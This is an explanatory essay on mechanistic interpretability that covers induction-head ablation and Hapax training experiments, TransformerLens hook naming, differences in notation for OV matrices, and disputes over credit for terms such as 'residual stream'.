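In every row, removing the selected heads lowered performance more than removing random ones. In Llama, removing the top 3% of heads brought performance on the letter task close to chance. InternLM2 was more robust, especially on word pairs, where removing even the top 3% lowered performance by only 6.5 percentage points.

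Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their induction pattern, so that a token couldn't attend to tokens that had followed earlier tokens similar to it. On the letter task, blocking the pattern in the top 3% of heads lowered Llama's accuracy to 58.7%, compared with 51.5% when they removed the heads. For InternLM2, blocking lowered accuracy more than removal did, to 61.2%.

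This suggests that the heads contribute mainly by retrieving information from those positions. But in the letter tasks, the researchers blocked attention to labels, line breaks and colons. Any head that uses the earlier answers must attend to the labels, so the experiment can't distinguish induction from other ways of using those answers.

On ordinary language tasks, they measured how much accuracy the model gained from ten examples compared with none. For judging whether sentences are subjective, removing the top 1% of Llama's heads reduced this gain by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. For judging the sentiment of film reviews, it reduced the gain by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without them. Results on other tasks were less consistent, and for detecting hate speech, the selected heads in Llama mattered no more than random ones. They excluded tasks on which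 examples hadn't helped the intact model.

These experiments are good evidence that heads with high prefix-matching scores support some few-shot learning in models of this size. They don't establish that induction heads are the main mechanism, as Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge, because removing one part of a model can't show what the other parts do. Random heads are also an easy comparison, because most of them probably have little to do with using examples. A more demanding test would compare induction heads with other heads that help the model use examples.

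Yin and Steinhardt (2025) made such a comparison in a study of function-vector heads, whose outputs compactly represent a task, such as giving a country's capital, and can make the model perform it. According to Şahin and colleagues, removing traditional induction heads damaged in-context learning less than removing function-vector heads did. Yin and Steinhardt also found that the difference in loss between early and late tokens depends strongly on induction heads but doesn't correlate well with few-shot accuracy.

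Some heads had high prefix-matching scores early in training and later became function-vector heads. Induction heads might therefore matter as a stage in training even if the finished model relies more on other heads. But this observation is correlational, and the heads might have become function-vector heads without first performing induction.

### Training a model without rewarding copying

Şahin and colleagues tested this possibility by training a model without rewarding it for copying. Their method, Hapax, is named after the linguists' term for a word that appears only once in a text. They trained two models, each with about a billion parameters, on the same 40 billion tokens. For the Hapax model, they left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had already appeared as a pair in the text. If "D urs ley" appears twice, the second "urs" and the second "ley" are left out.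 The second "D" is included unless the token before it was also the same. The model still receives the excluded tokens as input, so it can use them to predict others.

This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. It also made copying harmful to the model during training, because a successful copy did not lower the loss, while a failed one, such as predicting "Dursley" before the first "Potter", still raised it. The task results in the table count only tasks on which the difference between the two models was statistically significant.

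| Test | Hapax model compared with the ordinary model |
|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens | accuracy 66% lower |
| Tasks whose answer must come from the prompt | worse on 23 of 24 |
| Tasks that require a new answer | better on 13 of 21 |
| The same kind of task, with the correct answer removed from the examples | better on 24 of 25 |
| Fall in loss from token 50 to token 500 | much smaller, and eventually negative |
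| The same fall, at tokens that copying can't predict | slightly larger |

The Hapax model did poorly on the loss-based measure of in-context learning but well on many few-shot tasks. The results support the claim by Olsson and colleagues if in-context learning means a falling loss, since most of the fall depended on copying, but they are evidence against it if the term means inferring a task from examples and producing an answer that the prompt doesn't contain. For example, the Hapax model named the right capital for 42.3% of countries, compared with 29.6% for the ordinary model, and scored 78.8% on forming the past tense of verbs, compared with 54.6%.

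The sudden improvement early in training also seems to come from copying. When Şahin and colleagues measured only tokens that copying couldn't predict, the benefit of a longer context grew gradually. Repetition is very common in natural text, so learning to copy has a large effect on the average loss, which helps explain why the 2022 measure changed so abruptly.

The Hapax model was much worse at some few-shot tasks. Its accuracy fell from 64.1% to 15.8% on sentiment and from 34.5% to 7.4% on sorting news stories by topic. When a task has only a few possible answers, the correct one often appears among the examples, so copying helps even if the task isn't meant to test it. Removing examples with the correct answer eliminated nearly all of the ordinary model's advantage.

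This largely reconciles the results with those of Crosbie and Shutova. In their "Foo" and "Bar" tasks, as in their sentiment task, the examples supply a small set of labels. Induction heads should help here, because the model has to find the most similar example and copy its label. Neither study gives much reason to expect the same heads to be essential for naming a capital that isn't in the prompt.

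The Hapax model's poor result on the loss-based measure is partly a consequence of the method, because training never rewarded the model for predicting the excluded tokens, by induction or any other means. The experiment also shows only that abilities survive when induction is much weaker, not when it is absent, because the model still had some induction heads. Its ten best prefix-matching heads had an average score of 40%, compared with 61% in the ordinary model, and one scored close to 100%. However, six of the ten lowered the probability of the correct token, so they acted more like anti-induction heads.

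Prefix matching may be hard to eliminate because it forms easily once a model has previous-token heads. Şahin and colleagues took the output of a layer with such heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into an untrained one. The highest prefix-matching score among the untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, which is still low, but the heads that responded most were among those that later became the strongest prefix matchers.

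Hapax also doesn't rule out the fuzzy version of the 2022 hypothesis, since a model could still gain by matching similar tokens. Şahin and colleagues therefore trained a stricter version that also excluded a token if its pair closely resembled an earlier one, as "National" with a leading space resembles "National" without one. This removed 52.5% of the tokens from the loss. The stricter model did worse than the ordinary one on 18 of 24 tasks that require new answers, but better on 16 of 29 when the correct answer was missing from the examples.

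Yet it was the best of the three models on all but one of the translation tasks. Şahin and colleagues attribute this to words in different languages usually falling below the similarity threshold, which kept those tokens in the loss. Translation was one of the main examples of fuzzy induction in 2022, and even the stricter training still allowed the model to learn it.

Both Hapax models show what can develop without a reward for exact copying. An ordinary model, which gets that reward, might still use its induction heads for tasks that a Hapax model handles in another way. Only experiments on ordinary models can settle that. So far, the comparison by Yin and Steinhardt suggests that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads.

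## How research groups adopted and changed the terms

The use of "induction head" and other terms shifted after 2021. Other groups adopted the rest of the vocabulary too, to very different degrees. A writer may cite a term, use it as the standard way to describe a transformer, build it into software or a course, or give it a new meaning.

Citation counts for the Anthropic papers can't show how many researchers describe transformers in these terms. A count would include *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), which uses induction heads as its example of a mechanistic explanation but calls the vectors inside a language model "hidden states". It would also include any paper that cites the work to dispute it.

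Four researchers in Barcelona, in Groningen and at Meta published *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* in May 2024. It presents the whole transformer architecture in terms of the residual stream before discussing any research method. In August 2026, Wang, at St. John Fisher University, opened a paper by stating that a transformer connects its components through the residual stream.

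Anthropic itself made an early change to the meaning of "induction head". Olsson and colleagues published their behavioural definition on 8 March 2022, about three months after the paper that introduced the term.

### How the terms left Anthropic

Neel Nanda, a main contributor to the 2021 paper, produced some of the teaching material. By February 2023, he had left Anthropic and was doing independent research and making resources to help build the field (AXRP, 2023).

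Nanda wanted his glossary, which Saphra and Wiegreffe date to 2022, to be "a canonical source for explaining concepts in the field". He calls the residual stream the central object of a transformer. In the standard description, each layer feeds the next and skip connections run around the layers. Nanda finds this less helpful because the skip connection carries far more information than any single layer's output, and because layers often use information written two or more layers earlier. Both reasons are claims about trained models. The equations would be the same for a model in which every layer used only what the previous layer had written.

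Nanda also loosened the definition of a privileged basis by treating privilege as a matter of degree, because the Adam optimizer and numerical rounding both slightly favour the standard axes.

Researchers took the vocabulary with them when they changed jobs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists Nanda at Google DeepMind, with co-authors from Anthropic, Apollo Research and Northeastern University. Two of the Apollo authors, Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, worked at Goodfire by April 2026. But an author list shows only who worked together, so it is weak evidence of the words a laboratory uses. OpenAI at first influenced Anthropic, rather than the reverse. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, OpenAI researchers wrote the Circuits thread on vision models between March 2020 and April 2021, and some of them then moved to Anthropic and applied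 the approach to language.

Redwood Research's study of indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary, also spread the terms. Redwood's researchers traced a circuit of about two dozen heads in GPT-2 Small, a model that anyone could download. Saphra and Wiegreffe list the study among the first papers this community published at academic conferences. The circuit has since become a standard for checking new methods. For example, the group of 30 heads that Wang found from the weights alone contained two of the circuit's three name movers.

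### Names in software

Nanda created the software library TransformerLens for this kind of research. Users run a model and read or change the vectors inside it at named places called hooks. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that a hook passes its input on unchanged unless the user attaches a function to it. Users have to type a vector's name to get it, so they learn the library's vocabulary.

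The older names were the same for every architecture and included an abbreviation of "residual". TransformerLens (2026) released version 3.0 on 17 April 2026, with a new way of loading models that supports 48 architectures and about 9,000 models. Its preferred names follow the structure of the underlying model more closely:

| Vector | Older name | Preferred name in version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering block 5 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.5.hook_in` |
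| Residual stream leaving block 5 | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.5.hook_out` |
| Queries in block 5 | `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` | `blocks.5.attn.q.hook_out` |
| Token embeddings | `hook_embed` | `embed.hook_out` |

The preferred names no longer include the word "residual", though the documentation still uses it to explain them. The old names still work through a compatibility layer. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, the old loader is deprecated and will be removed in the next major version.

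The weight matrices are still called `W_Q`, `W_K`, `W_V` and `W_O`, but their contents may differ. By default, the old loader folded the gains of layer normalisation into the neighbouring weights and centred those weights, whereas TransformerLens now keeps the weights as the model's developers published them. In the earlier example of folding, the gains were (2, 1, 0.5) and the next matrix had a row (1, 1, 2). If that row belonged to a query matrix, the old loader would return (2, 1, 1) and the new one (1, 1, 2). A script that multiplies out a QK matrix can therefore give a different result after the upgrade. Compatibility mode restores the old numbers.

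TransformerLens isn't fully consistent in its use of the terms. A code comment, shown in *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, counts the outputs of attention and MLP layers among "residual stream vectors". By the 2021 definition, these outputs are contributions to the stream. The comment seems to use the phrase for any vector that has the stream's length and is in the same space.

TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* is more seriously confusing because it lists the hook `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention layer's own output. In the worked example of the residual stream, these would be (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0). One hook can't return both, so a user needs to check which vector it gives. The same page also introduces a hook called `hook_hidden_states` on the attention layer, although "hidden state"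 usually means the running vector.

### Courses and a textbook

David Bau's research group at Northeastern University adopted the vocabulary for a course in autumn 2024. In the notes for 4 October, Loftus and colleagues argue for a common notation because interpretability moves quickly and its notation has not been well standardised. They write that students who know exactly what "residual stream" and "attention" refer to can use one mental map of the transformer to read many papers. They adopt the primer's notation and propose to describe the 2021 paper in it too, but when they reach that paper they return to Anthropic's notation, which uses column vectors instead of the primer's row vectors.

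Six days later, the course covered induction heads. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) teaches QK and OV circuits, the three kinds of composition and the two-head mechanism. It defines induction heads by their behaviour (prefix matching and copying), but it puts this definition under a heading about the mechanistic interpretation and explains prefix matching by K-composition. A student could easily conclude that any head that does prefix matching and copying must use that mechanism.

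Their notes also repeat the mistaken wording from the corrected version of the 2022 paper, in which the head attends to tokens that "were followed by" the current one. Their informal explanation contains a different mistake. Demidov and Goswami say that if "cat sat" appeared earlier and the model now sees "cat", the previous-token head looks back and recalls that "sat" came next. In the 2021 mechanism, the previous-token head only marks "sat" as preceded by "cat", and the induction head does the searching. The errors don't affect the demonstration that accompanies the notes, but they show how a definition can change when teachers paraphrase it.

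Demidov and Goswami go on to describe a study by Aditya Singh, Ted Moskovitz, Andrew Saxe and others of how induction heads form. The model saw pictures of handwritten characters with their labels and had to label one more character. The researchers held selected steps of the computation fixed during training and recorded how the sudden improvement in loss shifted. They divided the mechanism into three subcircuits:

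- one attends to the previous token and copies it forward;
- one matches queries with keys;
- one copies the label to the output.

These correspond to the three numbers that Muşat and colleagues later identified in their simplified model. The study also used "induction head" for a head that labels images, a task in which the input need not contain repeated text. Goswami cautions that induction heads may form differently in models that learn more complex tasks.

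Textbooks can still present the terms as specialist vocabulary from a research method rather than as the ordinary description of a transformer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), which came out of its authors' graduate course, introduces transformers in its second chapter. Its headings don't mention the residual stream until chapter 21, on mechanistic interpretability, about 350 pages later. A heading in the same chapter calls induction heads "the prototypical circuit".

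### The same matrices in different notation

Most differences in notation are harmless, but the OV matrix can catch readers out. Suppose the stream has two coordinates and the head's values have one. In the 2021 notation, let $W_V = (1, 2)$ and let $W_O$ be the column (3, 4). The primer uses row vectors and transposes both weight matrices, so it multiplies them in the opposite order:

$$W_O W_V = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 6 \\ 4 & 8 \end{bmatrix} \quad \text{(2021)}, \qquad W_V W_O = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 6 & 8 \end{bmatrix} \quad \text{(primer)}.$$

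Both papers call the result $W_{OV}$. Given the stream vector (1, 0), both heads add (3, 4) if the vector is written as a column to the right of the first paper's matrix and as a row to the left of the primer's. Someone who multiplied the primer's matrix by the column vector would get (3, 6) instead.

The QK matrix is the same in both notations because it takes a vector on each side. Wang writes $W_{OV} = W_O W_V^\top$, which gives the 2021 matrix because he stores the value weights transposed. Transposing a matrix changes neither its eigenvalues nor its Frobenius norm, so these choices don't affect the standard composition scores or eigenvalue tests for copying.

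Some writers mix newer and older terms. Musat and colleagues define a matrix as the residual stream and, a few lines later, call one of its columns "hidden activations". An online post, *gears level mental models of transformer interpretability*, uses "residual hidden states". The table lists these variants along with others that change the meaning.

| 2021 term | Variant | Where it appears | Does the meaning differ? |
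|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | hidden states | Saphra and Wiegreffe | Same vector, but the name doesn't imply a running sum |
| Residual stream | residual stream state, intermediate representation | the primer | No, it is the stream's value at one point |
| Residual stream | hidden activations | Musat and colleagues | No |
| Residual stream | residual hidden states | *gears level mental models* | No |
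| Residual stream | residual stream vectors | TransformerLens | Yes, it includes layer outputs |
| MLP layer | feed-forward network | the primer | No |
| $W_O$ | $W_P$ | Musat and colleagues | No |
| OV matrix | OV circuit | the primer | Same matrix, but "OV circuit" meant the vocabulary table in 2021 |
| OV circuit | full OV circuit | the primer | No |
| Composition score | coupling coefficient | Wang | Same for heads, extended to all components |
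| QK circuit | interactions between pieces of the weights | Bushnaq and colleagues | Yes, a piece can span several heads |
| Induction | inductive reasoning | Musat and colleagues | Yes, much broader |

"OV circuit" is the term most likely to mislead readers, because its two meanings appear in similar formulas and both papers are standard introductions.

### New uses in research

Loftus and colleagues teach *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, by Guy Dar, Mor Geva and others, as a sequel to the 2021 paper. Where the 2021 paper had extended only the QK and OV matrices to the vocabulary, Dar and Geva's group did this for every weight matrix, including those of the MLP layers. Let $E$ be the embedding matrix, with one column per token, and choose $E'$ so that $EE'$ is the identity. Any product of two matrices that meet in the stream can then be rewritten as

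$$AB = (AE)(E'B).$$

Each row of $AE$ has one number per token in the vocabulary, so a researcher can find the tokens with the largest numbers without running the model.

This identity holds for any matrix $E$ that has such an $E'$, even a random one, so it doesn't show that the rewritten matrices mean anything. The evidence that they do comes from the group's experiments. They compared two BERT models trained separately on the same data. After they translated the weights into vocabulary terms, layers in one model matched layers in the other. Without the translation, the matching looked random. When they trained GPT-2 to judge film reviews, the changes in its weights corresponded to words that express opinions about films.

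Theorists have used the terms to prove results about simplified models. In July 2026 Musat and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Stanford, studied attention-only transformers on a family of tasks in which the next token depends on short blocks of earlier tokens. These tasks include ordinary induction, indirect object identification, and "$k$-hop induction", which chains several lookups. If a text contains "A B" and "B C" and ends in "A", the two-hop answer is C, but an ordinary induction head would predict B. The term "induction" here therefore covers some problems that an induction head gets wrong.

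In their proof, Musat and colleagues follow what heads write to the residual stream along the same paths as in path expansion. They prove that gradient descent can change such a model in only a limited number of ways, each corresponding to a simple action, such as matching a token or moving back one position. The proof covers only models whose weights already have this restricted form when training starts, though in their experiments training also drew other models towards it. The 2021 terms fit this work unusually well because the models lack the same components that Elhage and colleagues left out.

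In April 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the names "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" in their work on trained language models, but no longer treated the attention head as the basic unit. Their QK circuit consists of interactions between pieces of the weights, most of which span several heads. They also connect the pieces into graphs that trace particular behaviours, such as closing a bracket, which brings the two older senses of "circuit" closer together.

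### The dispute over credit

The spread of this vocabulary annoyed some researchers who had studied language models for longer. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain the conflict through the history of the word "mechanistic", for which they find four meanings. Strictly, it describes research that identifies causal steps between a network's input and output. More loosely, it covers any study of a model's internals. It can also refer to work by a particular community, whatever its methods, and some people now apply it to all interpretability research.

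Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from other interpretability research, which at the time mostly concerned image classifiers and mainly produced maps of important pixels. Saphra and Wiegreffe accept that his approach was new in computer vision. But when it moved to language models in 2021, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) already had similar aims. They had analysed neural language models since at least 2016 and held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018, and their main conference series had given it a track in 2020.

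The newcomers often came from outside the field, and many worried that AI might threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums, where many NLP researchers didn't see their work. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI development. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often began their account of language models in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers could miss the earlier papers.

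NLP researchers publicly complained that the new community was rediscovering old results. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years, and Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing". Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Nanda's guide attributed activation patching (copying activations from one run into another) to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

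Their case is weaker on who belongs to which community. They classify papers by their lead authors' professional networks and backgrounds, which makes it hard to test claims about how the two communities' methods differ. They don't present the divide as complete. They credit the newer community with bringing energy, money and students to the field, and end by asking the two communities to work together.

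Elhage and colleagues had acknowledged in 2021 that little of their mathematics was new, and had named several predecessors. Later readers were sometimes less careful. Loftus and colleagues, for example, credit the 2021 paper with introducing the idea of the residual stream, although the phrase was already five years old and the running sum is part of the original design of residual networks. The primer divides the credit more fairly, citing both Elhage and colleagues and a 2021 paper by Goro Kobayashi and others for the rewriting of attention that produces the OV matrix. It also connects path expansion to a 2016 study that described residual networks as collections of many shallow networks.

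Induction heads are more plausibly a new idea. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that earlier studies had described individual attention heads with predictable behaviour, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads interact. They still consider that explanation incomplete. The strictest definition of "mechanistic" would require researchers to trace the whole causal path from input to output. For the text "A B A B A", that would include explaining how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting "B".

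Nanda's glossary instead lists induction heads as an end-to-end circuit. The disagreement is partly about what the name covers, since a single induction head is only one step in the two-head mechanism. In the attention-only models of 2021, that mechanism runs from the input tokens to the logits. No comparable account exists for large models, so the stricter judgement is right for them.

A shared vocabulary makes new papers easier to compare, but someone who learns to search for "residual stream" and "OV circuit" will miss relevant papers that use the older names "hidden state" and "value projection". A glossary that lists the older names beside the new ones could reduce this problem.

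### How to read the 2021 paper

Another dispute is over how far readers should trust this research. Buck Shlegeris, whose counterexample to the skip-trigram account is described earlier, raised it in an online discussion with Nanda, who had strongly recommended the 2021 paper. Shlegeris thought the paper's mathematical claim about one-layer models was wrong and that many readers took the hypothesis about induction heads to be much stronger than the evidence supported. He also doubted that one should interpret a model as a sum of paths when a softmax follows them, though he hadn't written up this argument.

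If he meant the final softmax, a path that adds 2 to a token's logit illustrates his doubt. If the token previously had a probability of 50%, the path raises it to 88%. If it had 1%, the path raises it to about 7%. The same contribution to the logit affects the prediction differently depending on everything else the model has computed. The sum of paths is still correct, but this limits what it can explain. A softmax inside an attention head is a bigger problem, because a change in one path can alter the weights that other paths depend on.

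Nanda accepted that readers should know about these criticisms and offered to add them to his recommendation. He agreed that the paper somewhat overstated how well one could interpret tiny attention-only models, but he recommended it mainly because it gives people a useful way to think about the parts of a transformer. On this view, the simple induction head is worth learning as an example of an algorithm attention can carry out, even if real heads don't follow it exactly.

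Shlegeris agreed that the idealised algorithm was worth thinking through, as long as readers knew it was only a small part of what the heads were doing. Redwood's causal scrubbing results partly support him, since the simple explanation scored only 35%. But refined versions with the same basic steps scored up to 91%, so his caveat seems too strong for that model if those versions count as the same algorithm.

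The two men disagreed more about the paper's purpose than about the facts. A student learning how attention heads can work together loses little by starting with the ideal case, but a researcher trying to explain a particular model's behaviour can't rely on it in the same way, because the heads in that model may do something else.
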